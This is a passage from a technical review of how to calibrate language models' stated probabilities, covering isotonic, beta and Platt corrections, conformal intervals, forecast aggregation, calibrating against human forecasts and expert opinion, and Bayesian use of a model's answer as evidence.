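In this example the only violation is between the second and third forecasts, where 1 comes before 0. Pooling them gives 0.5 for both. The sequence 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 never decreases, so the algorithm stops.

On these five questions, the map improves the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.10. But it changes a stated 55% to 0 and a stated 85% to 1, and later evidence cannot change a probability of 0 or 1. This can also happen in real, larger data sets at either end of the range, where a few adjacent forecasts may all have the same outcome. An analyst who plans to update the corrected values should cap them short of 0 and 1 or use a smoother map.

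With enough data, the flexibility of isotonic regression is an advantage. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out that isotonic regression can correct curved errors that temperature scaling cannot, although the study used probabilities from inside the models. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method to stated confidence. For one model, it cut the ECE on six of seven data sets, in one case from 0.322 to 0.038. On the seventh, the ECE was already low and rose from 0.014 to 0.019. The corrected confidence was competitive with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. That result supports the claim that access through the interface alone can be enough.

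Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a compromise between the two approaches. It has three parameters:

corrected log-odds = a × ln p − b × ln(1 − p) + c

Here p is the stated probability. If a equals b, the formula is the same as Platt scaling. If they differ, the correction can be strong at one end of the range and weak at the other. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a stated 95% becomes 81%, while a stated 5% stays at 5%. This would suit a model that is overconfident only about things it expects to happen. The formula is exactly right if the stated probabilities follow one Beta distribution for events that happened and another for events that didn't.

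Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, compared four of these maps. They had models rate texts for qualities such as politeness and state how likely each rating was to fall close to the human one. These are GPT-5-mini's average results over nine data sets:

| Correction | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.485 |
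| Temperature | 0.256 | 0.249 |
| Platt | 0.031 | 0.157 |
| Beta | 0.023 | 0.160 |
| Isotonic | 0.026 | 0.162 |

Wang, Deng and Yang found that after temperature scaling, GPT-5-mini's Brier score was almost exactly what it would have been if the model had stated 50% every time. The other three maps did much better. They nevertheless prefer temperature scaling, because they think the other maps destroy the information in the model's confidence by pushing nearly all the corrected values close to the base rate. But Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps every answer in its original order, so it preserves that part of the information. If corrected values bunch together, the most likely reason is that the stated confidence contained little signal, and a prior close to the base rate is then the right one to use.

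### Conformal prediction for intervals

Intervals need a different correction because there is no stated probability to adjust. Conformal prediction widens each interval until intervals made the same way would have covered the correct answers to past questions often enough. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models' estimates of population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Each answer consisted of a best estimate ŷ and a 95% interval from l to u.

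They set aside 30% of the questions for calibration. For each of these they divided the error by the width of the stated interval:

score = |y − ŷ| / (u − l)

If there are n calibration questions and the intervals should miss a share α of the time, the method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Call that score q. The corrected interval for a new question is then

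ŷ − q(u − l) to ŷ + q(u − l).

Suppose q is 1.8 and the model estimates 30%, with an interval from 25% to 35%. The stated interval is 10 points wide. Multiplying that width by q gives 18 points, so the corrected interval extends 18 points on either side of the estimate, from 12% to 48%. If q were 0.5, the interval would stay the same.

The coverage guarantee relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls among the lowest k is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The argument holds whatever the shape of the errors or the quality of the model, but it fails if the new question comes from a harder field or a later period than the calibration questions.

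Small samples make the method crude. With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, k is 30, so the largest error sets the width of every corrected interval. With fewer than 19 questions, k is larger than n and the method gives no finite interval. Hobor and colleagues flag groups with fewer than 15 calibration questions as too small, a threshold slightly too low for 95% intervals.

Coverage after correction came close to 95% for most combinations of model and data set. This is an average over questions, so the intervals could still cover 99% of easy answers and only 85% of hard ones. The corrected intervals are also always symmetric around the estimate, which can produce impossible values. If a model estimates that 3% of people have a disease and gives an interval from 2% to 6%, a q of 1.8 produces a lower limit below zero. An analyst who wants a prior must also choose a distribution for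 the interval. Treating 12% to 48% as the middle 95% of a normal distribution gives a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, but nothing in the method supports the normal shape.

### Why an average may need a slope above 1

A single overconfident forecast needs a slope below 1 to reduce its confidence to what the evidence supports. Averaging several forecasts makes the result underconfident, so it needs a slope above 1, because an average doesn't add up the evidence behind them.

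Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each correctly states 80%, so their average is also 80%. But someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the ratios, get odds of 16 to 1, and state 94%. The right correction therefore doubles the average's log-odds, which is a slope of 2. If both forecasters had read the same article, 80% would be right and the slope should be 1. So the right slope for an average of well-calibrated forecasts depends on how much of their information the forecasters share.

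The two effects can work against each other. If each forecaster's overconfidence calls for a slope of 0.6, the correct slope is 1.2 for the average of two independent forecasts and 0.6 for the average of two forecasts based on the same evidence. Repeated answers from one model are probably closer to the second case, unless each run searches for its own information.

Averaging probabilities also pulls the result towards the middle when forecasts are noisy. The average of 99%, 95% and 80% is 91%, but if one averages their log-odds and converts back, the result is 95%. Statisticians therefore often combine forecasts with the formula

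log-odds of the combined forecast = d × average log-odds,

where a d above 1 pushes the result towards 0 or 1. They call this extremizing. It is identical to Platt scaling with slope d and no intercept, applied to a geometric average of the forecasts.

### The AIA Forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) worked out that equivalence in *AIA Forecaster* while building a forecasting system at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents, running on OpenAI's o3 by default, each search the news and forecast the event independently. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among them, searches further to resolve these, and replaces the average forecast only if it has high confidence in its revision. The last step is Platt scaling with a fixed slope of √3 (about 1.73), which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. Alur and colleagues took the slope from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden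 (2022) to avoid tuning it to their own test questions.

On 498 ForecastBench questions, one randomly chosen agent had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the plain average of ten had 0.1140. The team then tried several corrections, some with a slope fixed in advance and some fitted to data:

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted on the other ForecastBench questions | Fitted on a different benchmark |
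|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremizing | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed slope improved the average by 0.0064, more than going from one agent to ten did. Fitting the slope to the data added almost nothing. Isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling, perhaps because a few hundred questions are too few for such a flexible map.

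The complete system also had a Brier score of 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the median superforecaster and 0.1221 for o3 alone. Its lead over the superforecasters was not statistically significant. The test used events that had already happened, so search results could reveal the answers. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of the results did. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with several suspicious results, the Brier score changed by less than 1%.

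Most of the gain from the correction came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. Forecasts near 0% or 100% have little room to improve, and those near 50% hardly move. The correction can also make forecasts in the 20–40% and 60–80% ranges worse. For example, it turns 70% into 81%, which improves the expected Brier score only if more than about 76% of such events happen, the midpoint between the two forecasts. When a forecast is on the wrong side of 50%, the correction makes it worse.

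Alur and colleagues attribute the need for a high slope to hedging, which they think models probably learn when developers train them on human feedback. In one example, a model had to forecast whether a swimming record would survive another month. The model cited the record's age of 14 years, calculated a better than 99% chance that it would survive any given week, and then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The record survived, and a slope of √3 would have raised the 97% forecast to 99.8%.

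Hedging is probably not the whole explanation, though. The team also found that a slope of 1.72 most improved the superforecasters' median forecasts, even though those people had no such training. Like the system's forecasts, theirs combine several judgements based on partly different information. The best slope for the AIA Forecaster was higher, at 2.27, so hedging may also contribute.

A slope of √3 can make an average of forecasts less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied it to averages of several model forecasts, and the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. It also made the forecasts less coherent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and a squared measure of how far they missed rose by 61%. An analyst with resolved questions should therefore use them to fit the slope, or at least to check √3 before applying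 it.

### What an increasing map cannot change

None of these corrections fixes forecasts that rank questions poorly. A strictly increasing map keeps questions in the same order of probability, so it cannot change the AUROC. Shen proves this by showing that the questions with a corrected probability above any threshold are exactly those whose stated probability was above some other threshold. Any split of the questions that is possible after correction was therefore possible before it. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) concludes that Platt or temperature scaling works only if higher confidence already goes with higher accuracy.

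Isotonic regression can lose information about ranking because it gives the same value to forecasts that it pools. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of about 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, and in the worst cases to one. A map with a separate offset for each question source can change how forecasts rank across sources, but not within a source.

Some models' stated confidence has very little ranking to preserve. The largest Gemma 3 model in Shen's study answered 89% of the science questions correctly, and Platt scaling brought its ECE down to 0.051. But its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. After correction, an analyst could reasonably assign a probability of about 89% to any of its answers to such questions, but would have almost no idea which ones to double-check.

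## The case for taking experts' distributions as the target

All the corrections in the previous section need questions with known answers, but the true values of many numbers in a risk model will never be known. If an engineer puts the annual chance that a certain dam fails at 1 in 10,000, nobody can observe the dam for long enough to check. Some researchers therefore correct models against the distributions that people give for the same questions. Their best argument is that even when an outcome is known, a single yes or no doesn't show how wide a distribution over a probability should be.

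### Why a single outcome cannot fix the width

In the earlier example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) share a mean of 0.6, which is the overall chance each gives the event. Each therefore gets a log score of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if the event happens and −ln 0.4 = 0.92 if it doesn't. Adding more questions with one outcome each doesn't help distinguish narrow distributions from wide ones, because every score depends only on a mean. But the two distributions are very different as priors. If a process with this unknown success rate succeeds in two of ten trials, the posterior mean is 0.53 with Beta(30, 20) and 0.33 with Beta(3, 2).

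One could instead score the whole distribution by averaging the Brier score over it. For a distribution with mean m and an outcome y, the average is

(m − y)² + variance.

Beta(30, 20) has a variance of 0.005 and Beta(3, 2) has a variance of 0.04, so the narrower distribution scores better whatever the outcome. A model trained on this score learns false precision. Developers can add a penalty for narrow distributions, but the strength of the penalty then determines the width. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) reports this result from experiments with several sample sizes and describes the resulting widths as arbitrary.

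Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that the scores then in use gave models no incentive to report their own ignorance faithfully. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), they conclude that there seems to be no score that does. The core of the problem is simple for a yes-or-no event. Whatever distribution a forecaster reports, the expected score is

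m × (score if the event happens) + (1 − m) × (score if it doesn't),

where m is the mean of what the forecaster believes. The width of the belief doesn't appear. Someone who believes Beta(30, 20) and someone who believes Beta(3, 2) therefore have the same reasons to report either one.

Repeated observations of the same case can show whether a model is uncertain because the case is ambiguous or because the model can't read it. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, imagine a model that gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast for each of many X-rays. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, with the model unable to tell them apart. One doctor's opinion per scan can't distinguish these situations, because half the opinions are "yes" in both. With two independent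 opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans but never on the clear ones. Ahdritz and colleagues note that repeated observation is impossible for things that happen only once, such as a patient's health outcome. An election also happens only once, but an analyst can ask more than one forecaster about it.

The argument doesn't apply to every quantity that analysts elicit. Outcomes show whether the intervals were too narrow when the unknown is a number that somebody will measure, or when it is a failure rate and each component has several trials. The width also doesn't matter when the analyst updates the probability of a single event with a known likelihood ratio, because that update uses only the mean. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) therefore give the same posterior probability. The width matters when the unknown is a rate and the analyst will update it with new trials,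 or when the analyst has to decide whether to look for more information.

### The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator

Dai and colleagues built the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator to learn the missing width from people's forecasts. It takes the text of a question and an initial forecast, such as 20%, from any language model. A much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, processes both, and a small neural network converts its output into the parameters and weights of five Beta distributions.

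The output is the weighted mixture of the five. Dai and colleagues require α and β to be above 1, which gives a single Beta distribution only one peak. A mixture can have several, so it can represent a crowd in which half the people say 20% and the other half say 80%. The mean of the mixture is the corrected forecast,

p̂ = Σ w × α/(α + β),

where w is the weight of each component. The variance of the mixture serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is the calibrator's own estimate, since the calibrator never sees how unsure the original model was.

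During training, the calibrator minimises the sum of two losses:

outcome loss = −ln p̂ if the event happened, and −ln(1 − p̂) if it didn't

human loss = KL(h, mixture)

Here h is the histogram of human forecasts for the question, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence described earlier. The outcome loss affects only the mean, while the human loss affects both the mean and the width.

Dai and colleagues first tested the idea on 30,000 artificial questions for which they knew the right distributions. For one group of questions, the right distribution was Beta(50, 10). Training on outcomes alone produced Beta(1.4, 0.4), whose mean was close (0.78 instead of 0.83) but which was far too wide. Adding simulated human forecasts produced Beta(44.8, 9.1). However, the simulated humans drew their forecasts from the right distribution, so the experiment doesn't test whether real forecasters do the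 same, which is the most important thing to find out about them.

The real data consisted of 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, more than half of them about politics and government. Dai and colleagues split them by date. The calibrator trained on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025, and the team used 1,917 from April to July to choose among versions. The 1,614 test questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the training data of all the language models ended. These are the test results for forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4:

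| Forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | KL from human histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 | – |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 | – |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.724 | – |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.732 | 9.00 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 | 8.78 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 | – |

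The calibrator trained on both signals had the best Brier score and AUROC of the corrections in the table, as it did for the other six language models. Much of the AUROC improvement came from reading the question, since the calibrator trained only on outcomes also improved AUROC.

Training on human forecasts improved the Brier score only slightly. Averaged over the seven models, the score was 0.166 for the stated forecasts, 0.138 after isotonic regression, 0.136 for the calibrator trained on outcomes, and 0.133 for the one trained on both outcomes and human forecasts. So human forecasts account for about 0.002 of the total improvement of 0.032, and isotonic regression alone achieved most of the rest. The comparison with Platt scaling also gives the calibrator an advantage, because Dai and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on only the 1,917 questions from April to July.

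Even the best of these scores is modest. Only 17% of the test events happened, so someone who knew that rate and always forecast 17% would have had a Brier score of 0.141. Claude Sonnet 4's stated forecasts scored worse than this baseline, and the calibrator's best result was 11% better than it.

The calibrator did about as well when it trained on human forecasts without any outcomes, which is more encouraging for this view. With Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts, it had a Brier score of 0.125 and an AUROC of 0.744. An analyst with a good panel and no resolved questions could in principle use the same method. However, the humans in the training data were very good forecasters, with a Brier score of 0.085 on those questions, compared with an average of 0.196 for the language models.

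### Does the calibrator learn the right width?

The last column of the table is the most direct test of whether the calibrator learned the crowd's distribution, and the result is poor. Training on human forecasts reduced the divergence by only 3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and by about 16% on average over the seven models. A flat distribution over 100 bins diverges from any histogram by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. If Dai and colleagues measured divergence as they did in training, a flat distribution would have matched the crowd better than the calibrator did on average. A few questions on which the calibrator gave almost no probability to the crowd's forecasts could explain much of this shortfall.

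Dai and colleagues also tested whether the calibrator's variance indicates which forecasts to trust. When they ranked the test questions by this variance, the Brier score rose steadily with it. The language models' stated confidence in their own forecasts was a much noisier guide, and lower confidence didn't generally go with larger errors. The variance across repeated forecasts from the same model did better than stated confidence, but it didn't distinguish well among the most uncertain questions.

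This is good evidence against using stated confidence as a measure of width, but weaker evidence that the calibrator's widths are right. The variance of a Beta distribution, m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1), and the expected Brier score of a well-calibrated forecast, m(1 − m), are both largest when the mean m is 0.5. So the calibrator's variance would predict its errors even if it gave every question the same α + β and had learned nothing about width. A stricter test would compare questions with the same mean and different variances.

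The human histograms may also not have the right width. Polymarket supplied 58% of the training questions, and its substitute histograms reflect price movements, not disagreement. The Metaculus histograms do show disagreement, but people can agree closely while each is very unsure, as the five engineers did. Bengs and colleagues point out that a proper score for width would need observations of probabilities, and that no such data can exist because each event has only one true probability. Human forecasts are stated as probabilities, but they are opinions about the true probability rather than observations of it.

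Another problem is timing, because the language models answered from memory while the human forecasters could follow the news. If a bill passes its final vote the day before a question about it closes, the latest human forecasts will be close to 100%. The calibrator then learns to assign high confidence even though the information available to the language model justified uncertainty.

Finally, users of forecasting sites aren't necessarily experts in the subjects they forecast. They may be very good at predicting elections but know little about how dams fail. The results therefore show what a calibrator can learn from a capable crowd on public questions, which may not match what it can learn from a risk analyst's five specialists.

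### Sparse and biased human forecasts

Dai and colleagues also trained the calibrator on deliberately damaged human data. The results below are again for Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts. They differ slightly from those in the main table because the team used fixed training settings.

| Human forecasts used in training | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.030 | 0.729 |
| All | 0.126 | 0.036 | 0.744 |
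| 10% of those for each question | 0.129 | 0.061 | 0.738 |
| A quarter replaced by random numbers | 0.131 | 0.084 | 0.740 |
| All raised by 10 points | 0.137 | 0.109 | 0.739 |
| All lowered by 10 points | 0.125 | 0.030 | 0.740 |
| All moved halfway towards 50% | 0.157 | 0.174 | 0.733 |
| All moved half as far again from 50% | 0.125 | 0.032 | 0.745 |

With only a tenth of the human forecasts, the calibrator still ranked questions better than with none, but its ECE doubled. This matters for expert elicitation because a panel may have fewer than ten members. Underconfident forecasters hurt the results most. When the team moved every human forecast halfway towards 50%, so that 90% became 70%, the corrected forecasts were worse than Claude Sonnet 4's stated forecasts.

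Overconfident forecasters, by contrast, seemed to do no harm. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the test questions, 83% of which were about events that didn't happen. Pushing low forecasts lower therefore usually improved the score, and so did lowering all forecasts by ten points. On questions with a more even split, the same bias could worsen the score. These scores also depend only on the mean of each distribution, so they don't measure how overconfident forecasters affect its width.

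### Labels on which people disagree

Researchers who train models to label texts and images have a similar dispute about targets. People often disagree about whether a comment is offensive or whether one sentence implies another. Researchers usually treat the majority's answer as the truth and calibrate the model against it.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that measuring calibration against majority answers can make a model that matches human judgments exactly look badly calibrated. The paper uses ChaosNLI, a data set in which 100 people judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A model that matched their votes perfectly would give 60% to an answer that 60 people chose. Its top answer would always be the majority's, so its accuracy would be 100%, but its average confidence would be only about 75%.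 Its expected calibration error (ECE) would therefore be 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary trained model. Calibrating the perfect model against majority answers would raise its confidence to 100% every time.

Baan and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the model's probabilities and the human votes on each item. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced the average distance from the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22.

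More recently, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, fitted corrections on ChaosNLI to either the majority answers or the full set of votes, and measured ECE against randomly drawn votes. For one model, temperature scaling left an ECE of 10.6% when fitted to the majority answers and 3.2% when fitted to all the votes. A more flexible correction fitted to all the votes left 2.6%. More flexible methods didn't help when fitted to the majority answers.

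Tao and colleagues also found that a single randomly chosen vote per item worked as well as all 100. This limits the parallel. A random vote is like the outcome of an event, and many single votes are enough to learn what share of people would give each answer. That share corresponds to the mean of a Beta distribution, not its width. The research on labels therefore supports using human judgements when they define the right answer, as with offensiveness, but doesn't show that they give the right width for the probability of an event.

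The choice of target also seems to matter more than elaborate training. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees et al., 2026) studied 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, each rated for severity by five people. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. Adjusting an existing model's probabilities to match the distribution of ratings achieved most of the benefit of retraining it, and the same was true on data sets about abuse and irony.

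Most of these studies used probabilities from inside a model, but Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used stated confidence in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*. They asked Qwen3-8B to label replies as sarcastic or not and to state its confidence, which they compared with the share of people who chose each label. The average gap was 42 points before training and 22 points after training on majority labels. Training the model to state the human level of agreement reduced the gap to 16 points, and a longer procedure with further rewards reduced it to 15. Putting two labelled examples in the prompt made the model slightly more accurate but widened the gap.

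Without such training, language models reflect human disagreement only weakly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 models disagreed with people mostly on texts that also divided people. In the studies with more reliable human coding, average agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. But a model may be no less sure of its answers to the ambiguous texts. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models 40 times each which emotion a text expressed. The spread of a model's answers correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24 with the spread of human answers. Isotonic regression brought three of the models' distributions 12–14% closer to the human ones and moved the fourth slightly further away. Some of the remaining gap may be noise, because only three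 to five people labelled each text.

### Experts are overconfident too

If experts' distributions are too narrow, a model that learns to match them will produce distributions that are too narrow, and there is plenty of evidence that experts' distributions often are. Most of the individual experts in Hanea and Nane's review had poor calibration scores, and *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) cites research in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value. If the errors follow a normal distribution, such intervals would have to be about 2.1 times as wide to reach 95%. A normal prior based on the original interval would therefore get more than four times the weight it should relative to new data.

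Professional forecasters can be overconfident too. The Irish Times' *professional forecasters cant forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but were right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. The New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, gives a more favourable account of economists in the same long-running survey. For forecasts up to about a year ahead, their stated uncertainty was in line with their errors. For longer horizons it wasn't, and Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) reports that the economists underestimated how much conditions could change.

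Defenders of expert targets can reply that the target only has to be better than the model, as the crowd was in Dai and colleagues' data. Analysts can also choose experts whose work gives them good feedback. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) summarises research by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts tend to be well calibrated only if they get consistent and detailed feedback on their errors, as expert bridge players do after every hand. Combining experts helps too. In Hanea and Nane's review, far fewer of the combined distributions than of the individual ones scored badly.

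Analysts can also correct experts' probabilities before using them as a target. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) describes a calibration coefficient for each expert that works like the slope in Platt scaling. If the prior odds are even, a coefficient of 0.5 turns an overconfident expert's 90% into 75%.

But estimating that coefficient requires questions with known answers, and so does checking that the experts are better than the model. Experts also need known outcomes to get feedback, so they are likely to be least reliable on questions that never resolve, where this view has the most to offer. A dam engineer may get regular feedback on repair times but none on annual failure rates of 1 in 10,000. The analyst can measure the engineer's overconfidence about repair times and apply the same correction to the failure rate, but can't check whether the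 engineer is equally overconfident about both.

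## The case for treating the model's answer as evidence

If a friend says "90%" about every claim, that answer gives you no reason to change your mind about any of them. A stated probability is informative only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. Some researchers therefore treat an adviser's answer as an observation, like a medical test result, and use it to update their own prior. This method doesn't require the stated probability to be accurate, and neither does correcting answers against outcomes.

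The idea of treating an adviser's answer as evidence comes from decision analysis. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, described how a decision maker could write down what they know about an expert and then use Bayes' rule to update on the expert's opinion. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, call this the external approach. Their internal approach assumes that an adviser has "true" probabilities and tries to recover them from distorted statements. The external approach needs only statements that vary with the truth, so it suits a language model, which may have no underlying belief to recover.

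### The rule for a single claim

For a claim that is either true or false, the answer takes the place of the evidence in the odds form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(answer | true) / P(answer | false).

The analyst supplies the prior odds and estimates the likelihood ratio from past questions. A model can give many different answers, so the analyst will have too few past cases of each one to estimate the ratio by counting. Analysts usually solve this by assuming a shape for two distributions, one of the model's answers when the claim is true and one of its answers when the claim is false.

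Let L be the stated log-odds. Suppose L follows a normal distribution with mean μ₁ for true claims and mean μ₀ for false ones, and with the same variance s² for both. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

[(L − μ₀)² − (L − μ₁)²] / 2s² = a × (L − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2), where a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/s².

The L² terms cancel because the variances are equal, which leaves a straight line in L. Adding the prior log-odds gives

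posterior log-odds = a × L + b, where b = prior log-odds − a × (μ₁ + μ₀)/2.

This is Platt scaling, the straight-line correction in log-odds. The derivation also shows that the slope is the gap between typical answers for true and false claims, divided by the variance of the answers. Refitting therefore undoes a uniform exaggeration. If all the log-odds double, the gap doubles but the variance quadruples, so the slope halves.

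For example, suppose the model's stated log-odds average 1.2 for true claims (77%) and −1.2 for false ones (23%), with a standard deviation of 2. The slope is 2.4/4 = 0.6. A stated 95% then has a likelihood ratio of 5.85, which raises a 50% prior to 85%.

The straight line depends on equal variances. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 for true claims and 2.5 for false ones. A stated 95% then has a likelihood ratio of 3.4, but a stated 99.9% has a ratio of 0.23, so the more confident answer is evidence against the claim. This could happen with a model whose most extreme answers are mostly mistakes, and no Platt map with a positive slope could represent this pattern.

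### When the base rate changes

A Platt map fitted to past questions has their base rate built into its intercept. If half of the past claims were true, the map in the example turns 95% into 85%. In a field where only 10% of claims are true, the old map still gives 85%, but multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio of 5.85 gives a probability of 39%. If only 2% of claims are true, the probability is 11%. The analyst can correct the map by adding the change in the base rate's log-odds to the intercept (−2.2 for a move from 50% to 10%), without refitting the slope.

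Half of the biology hypotheses that Igoe and colleagues used were true. A correction fitted to that balanced set would give probabilities that are far too high for a laboratory where one hypothesis in ten is true.

The likelihood ratio carries over only if the model's answers to true claims, and its answers to false ones, have the same distributions as before. That is plausible for a blood test, whose chemistry doesn't depend on how common the disease is. But a language model may give lower probabilities to all the claims in a field where true ones are obviously rare. An analyst who then also lowers the intercept counts that rarity twice. This is fairly easy to check when true claims are rare, because almost any sample of resolved questions will contain enough false claims to estimate the average log-odds the model gives them.

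### Information that the analyst and the model share

Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) show in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* that an analyst is right to adopt an adviser's probability unchanged if the adviser started with the same information and views as the analyst and has since learned more. Language models often don't meet this condition, because the analyst has recent news or private data that the model lacks. In that case, Dawid and colleagues advise analysts to count themselves as a second expert and combine the two opinions.

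In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris proved a simple rule for updating on an expert's opinion. The decision maker multiplies a calibrated expert's distribution by their own prior and rescales the result to add up to one. For a single claim, this means multiplying the expert's odds by the prior odds. In *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986), Clemen objected that the rule cannot account for dependence between the two opinions, which anyone who calibrates the expert properly has to deal with anyway.

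An example from Dawid and colleagues shows how much this can matter. An insurance broker knows that 11% of 42-year-olds and 18% of travelling salesmen have a motor accident each year, and has to assess a 42-year-old travelling salesman. Suppose the rate for all drivers is 8%. Both groups' rates are higher than that, but multiplying their odds gives a probability of only 2.6%, because the product counts the low overall rate twice. Dividing once by the overall odds removes the double count and gives 24%. This assumes that age and occupation are unrelated both among drivers who have accidents and among those who don't. The average of the two rates, 14.5%, is too low.

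In *Combining expert probabilities using the product of odds*, Frederic, Di Bacco and Lad (2012) analyse the general case, where two people each have some private information and also share some. They show that the product of the two people's odds captures all their relevant information. But as the insurance example shows, the right probability for a given product of odds depends on the information they share.

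A likelihood ratio learned from past questions leaves out the base rate, but not other evidence that the analyst and the model share. If both have relied on the same opinion poll, multiplying the analyst's prior odds by the model's likelihood ratio counts the poll twice. An analyst with a record of their own forecasts can avoid this by fitting a map with two inputs, their own log-odds and the model's. The slope on the model's log-odds then measures what the model adds.

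### Asking a model for regression priors

Researchers have developed this view furthest for regression, although the first studies used the models' distributions largely as stated. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) asked several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to answer as experts. They compared some of the models' priors with those of six psychologists, who had described typical effect sizes and correlations in their fields. Most models centred their priors for effect size on 0.2 to 0.25, and GPT-4 on about 0.5. The models' priors for correlations had little in common with the psychologists'.

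The widths of the priors depended more on the model than on the question. Over 25 tasks in fields such as healthcare and marketing, GPT models consistently gave narrower Beta priors than Llama models, and one small Mistral model occasionally gave an α of 1,000 or more, roughly equivalent to data with that many successes. Selby and colleagues also asked the models for typical December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities, then counted how many days of real data a simple statistical model needed to predict better than the prior. In many cases it needed only two, the minimum for calculating a standard deviation.

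Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) extended the method in *AutoElicit* by having a model rewrite the instructions to produce 100 versions of the prompt. They used each version to elicit a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient, then combined the answers into a mixture of 100 normal distributions. Their most convincing test used private data from home sensors that monitored 78 people with dementia, which couldn't have been in any model's training text. The task was to detect urinary tract infections, which a professional had to confirm with a urine test. With the elicited priors, the regression reached its best accuracy after about 15 labelled days, 220 days earlier in the study than without them.

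Capstick and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3.5-turbo could do the updating itself when given the data in the prompt. It behaved reliably like a linear model on only two of five data sets, and its updates were close to Bayes' rule on only one of those. This supports using the model for the prior and leaving the update to statistical software. But Capstick and colleagues compared their priors mainly with a normal prior on each coefficient with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Other standard priors, which also have mean 0 but whose width is estimated from the data, are often harder to beat.

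### Letting the data decide how much to trust the model

Zou and Liu audited this practice with stronger comparisons. Their approach keeps the model's mean for each coefficient but not its standard deviation. A formula for the simplest case, with uncorrelated features, shows why the standard deviation matters. Suppose the prior mean is wrong by δ, the prior's standard deviation is τ, and the noise in the data has variance σ². The prior then gives a more accurate estimate than the data alone at every sample size if δ² ≤ 2τ². Otherwise it helps only up to

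n = σ² / (δ² − 2τ²).

With σ² = 0.7 and δ = 0.3, a prior with τ = 0.1 helps only up to ten observations. A prior with the same mean and τ = 0.25 helps at every sample size.

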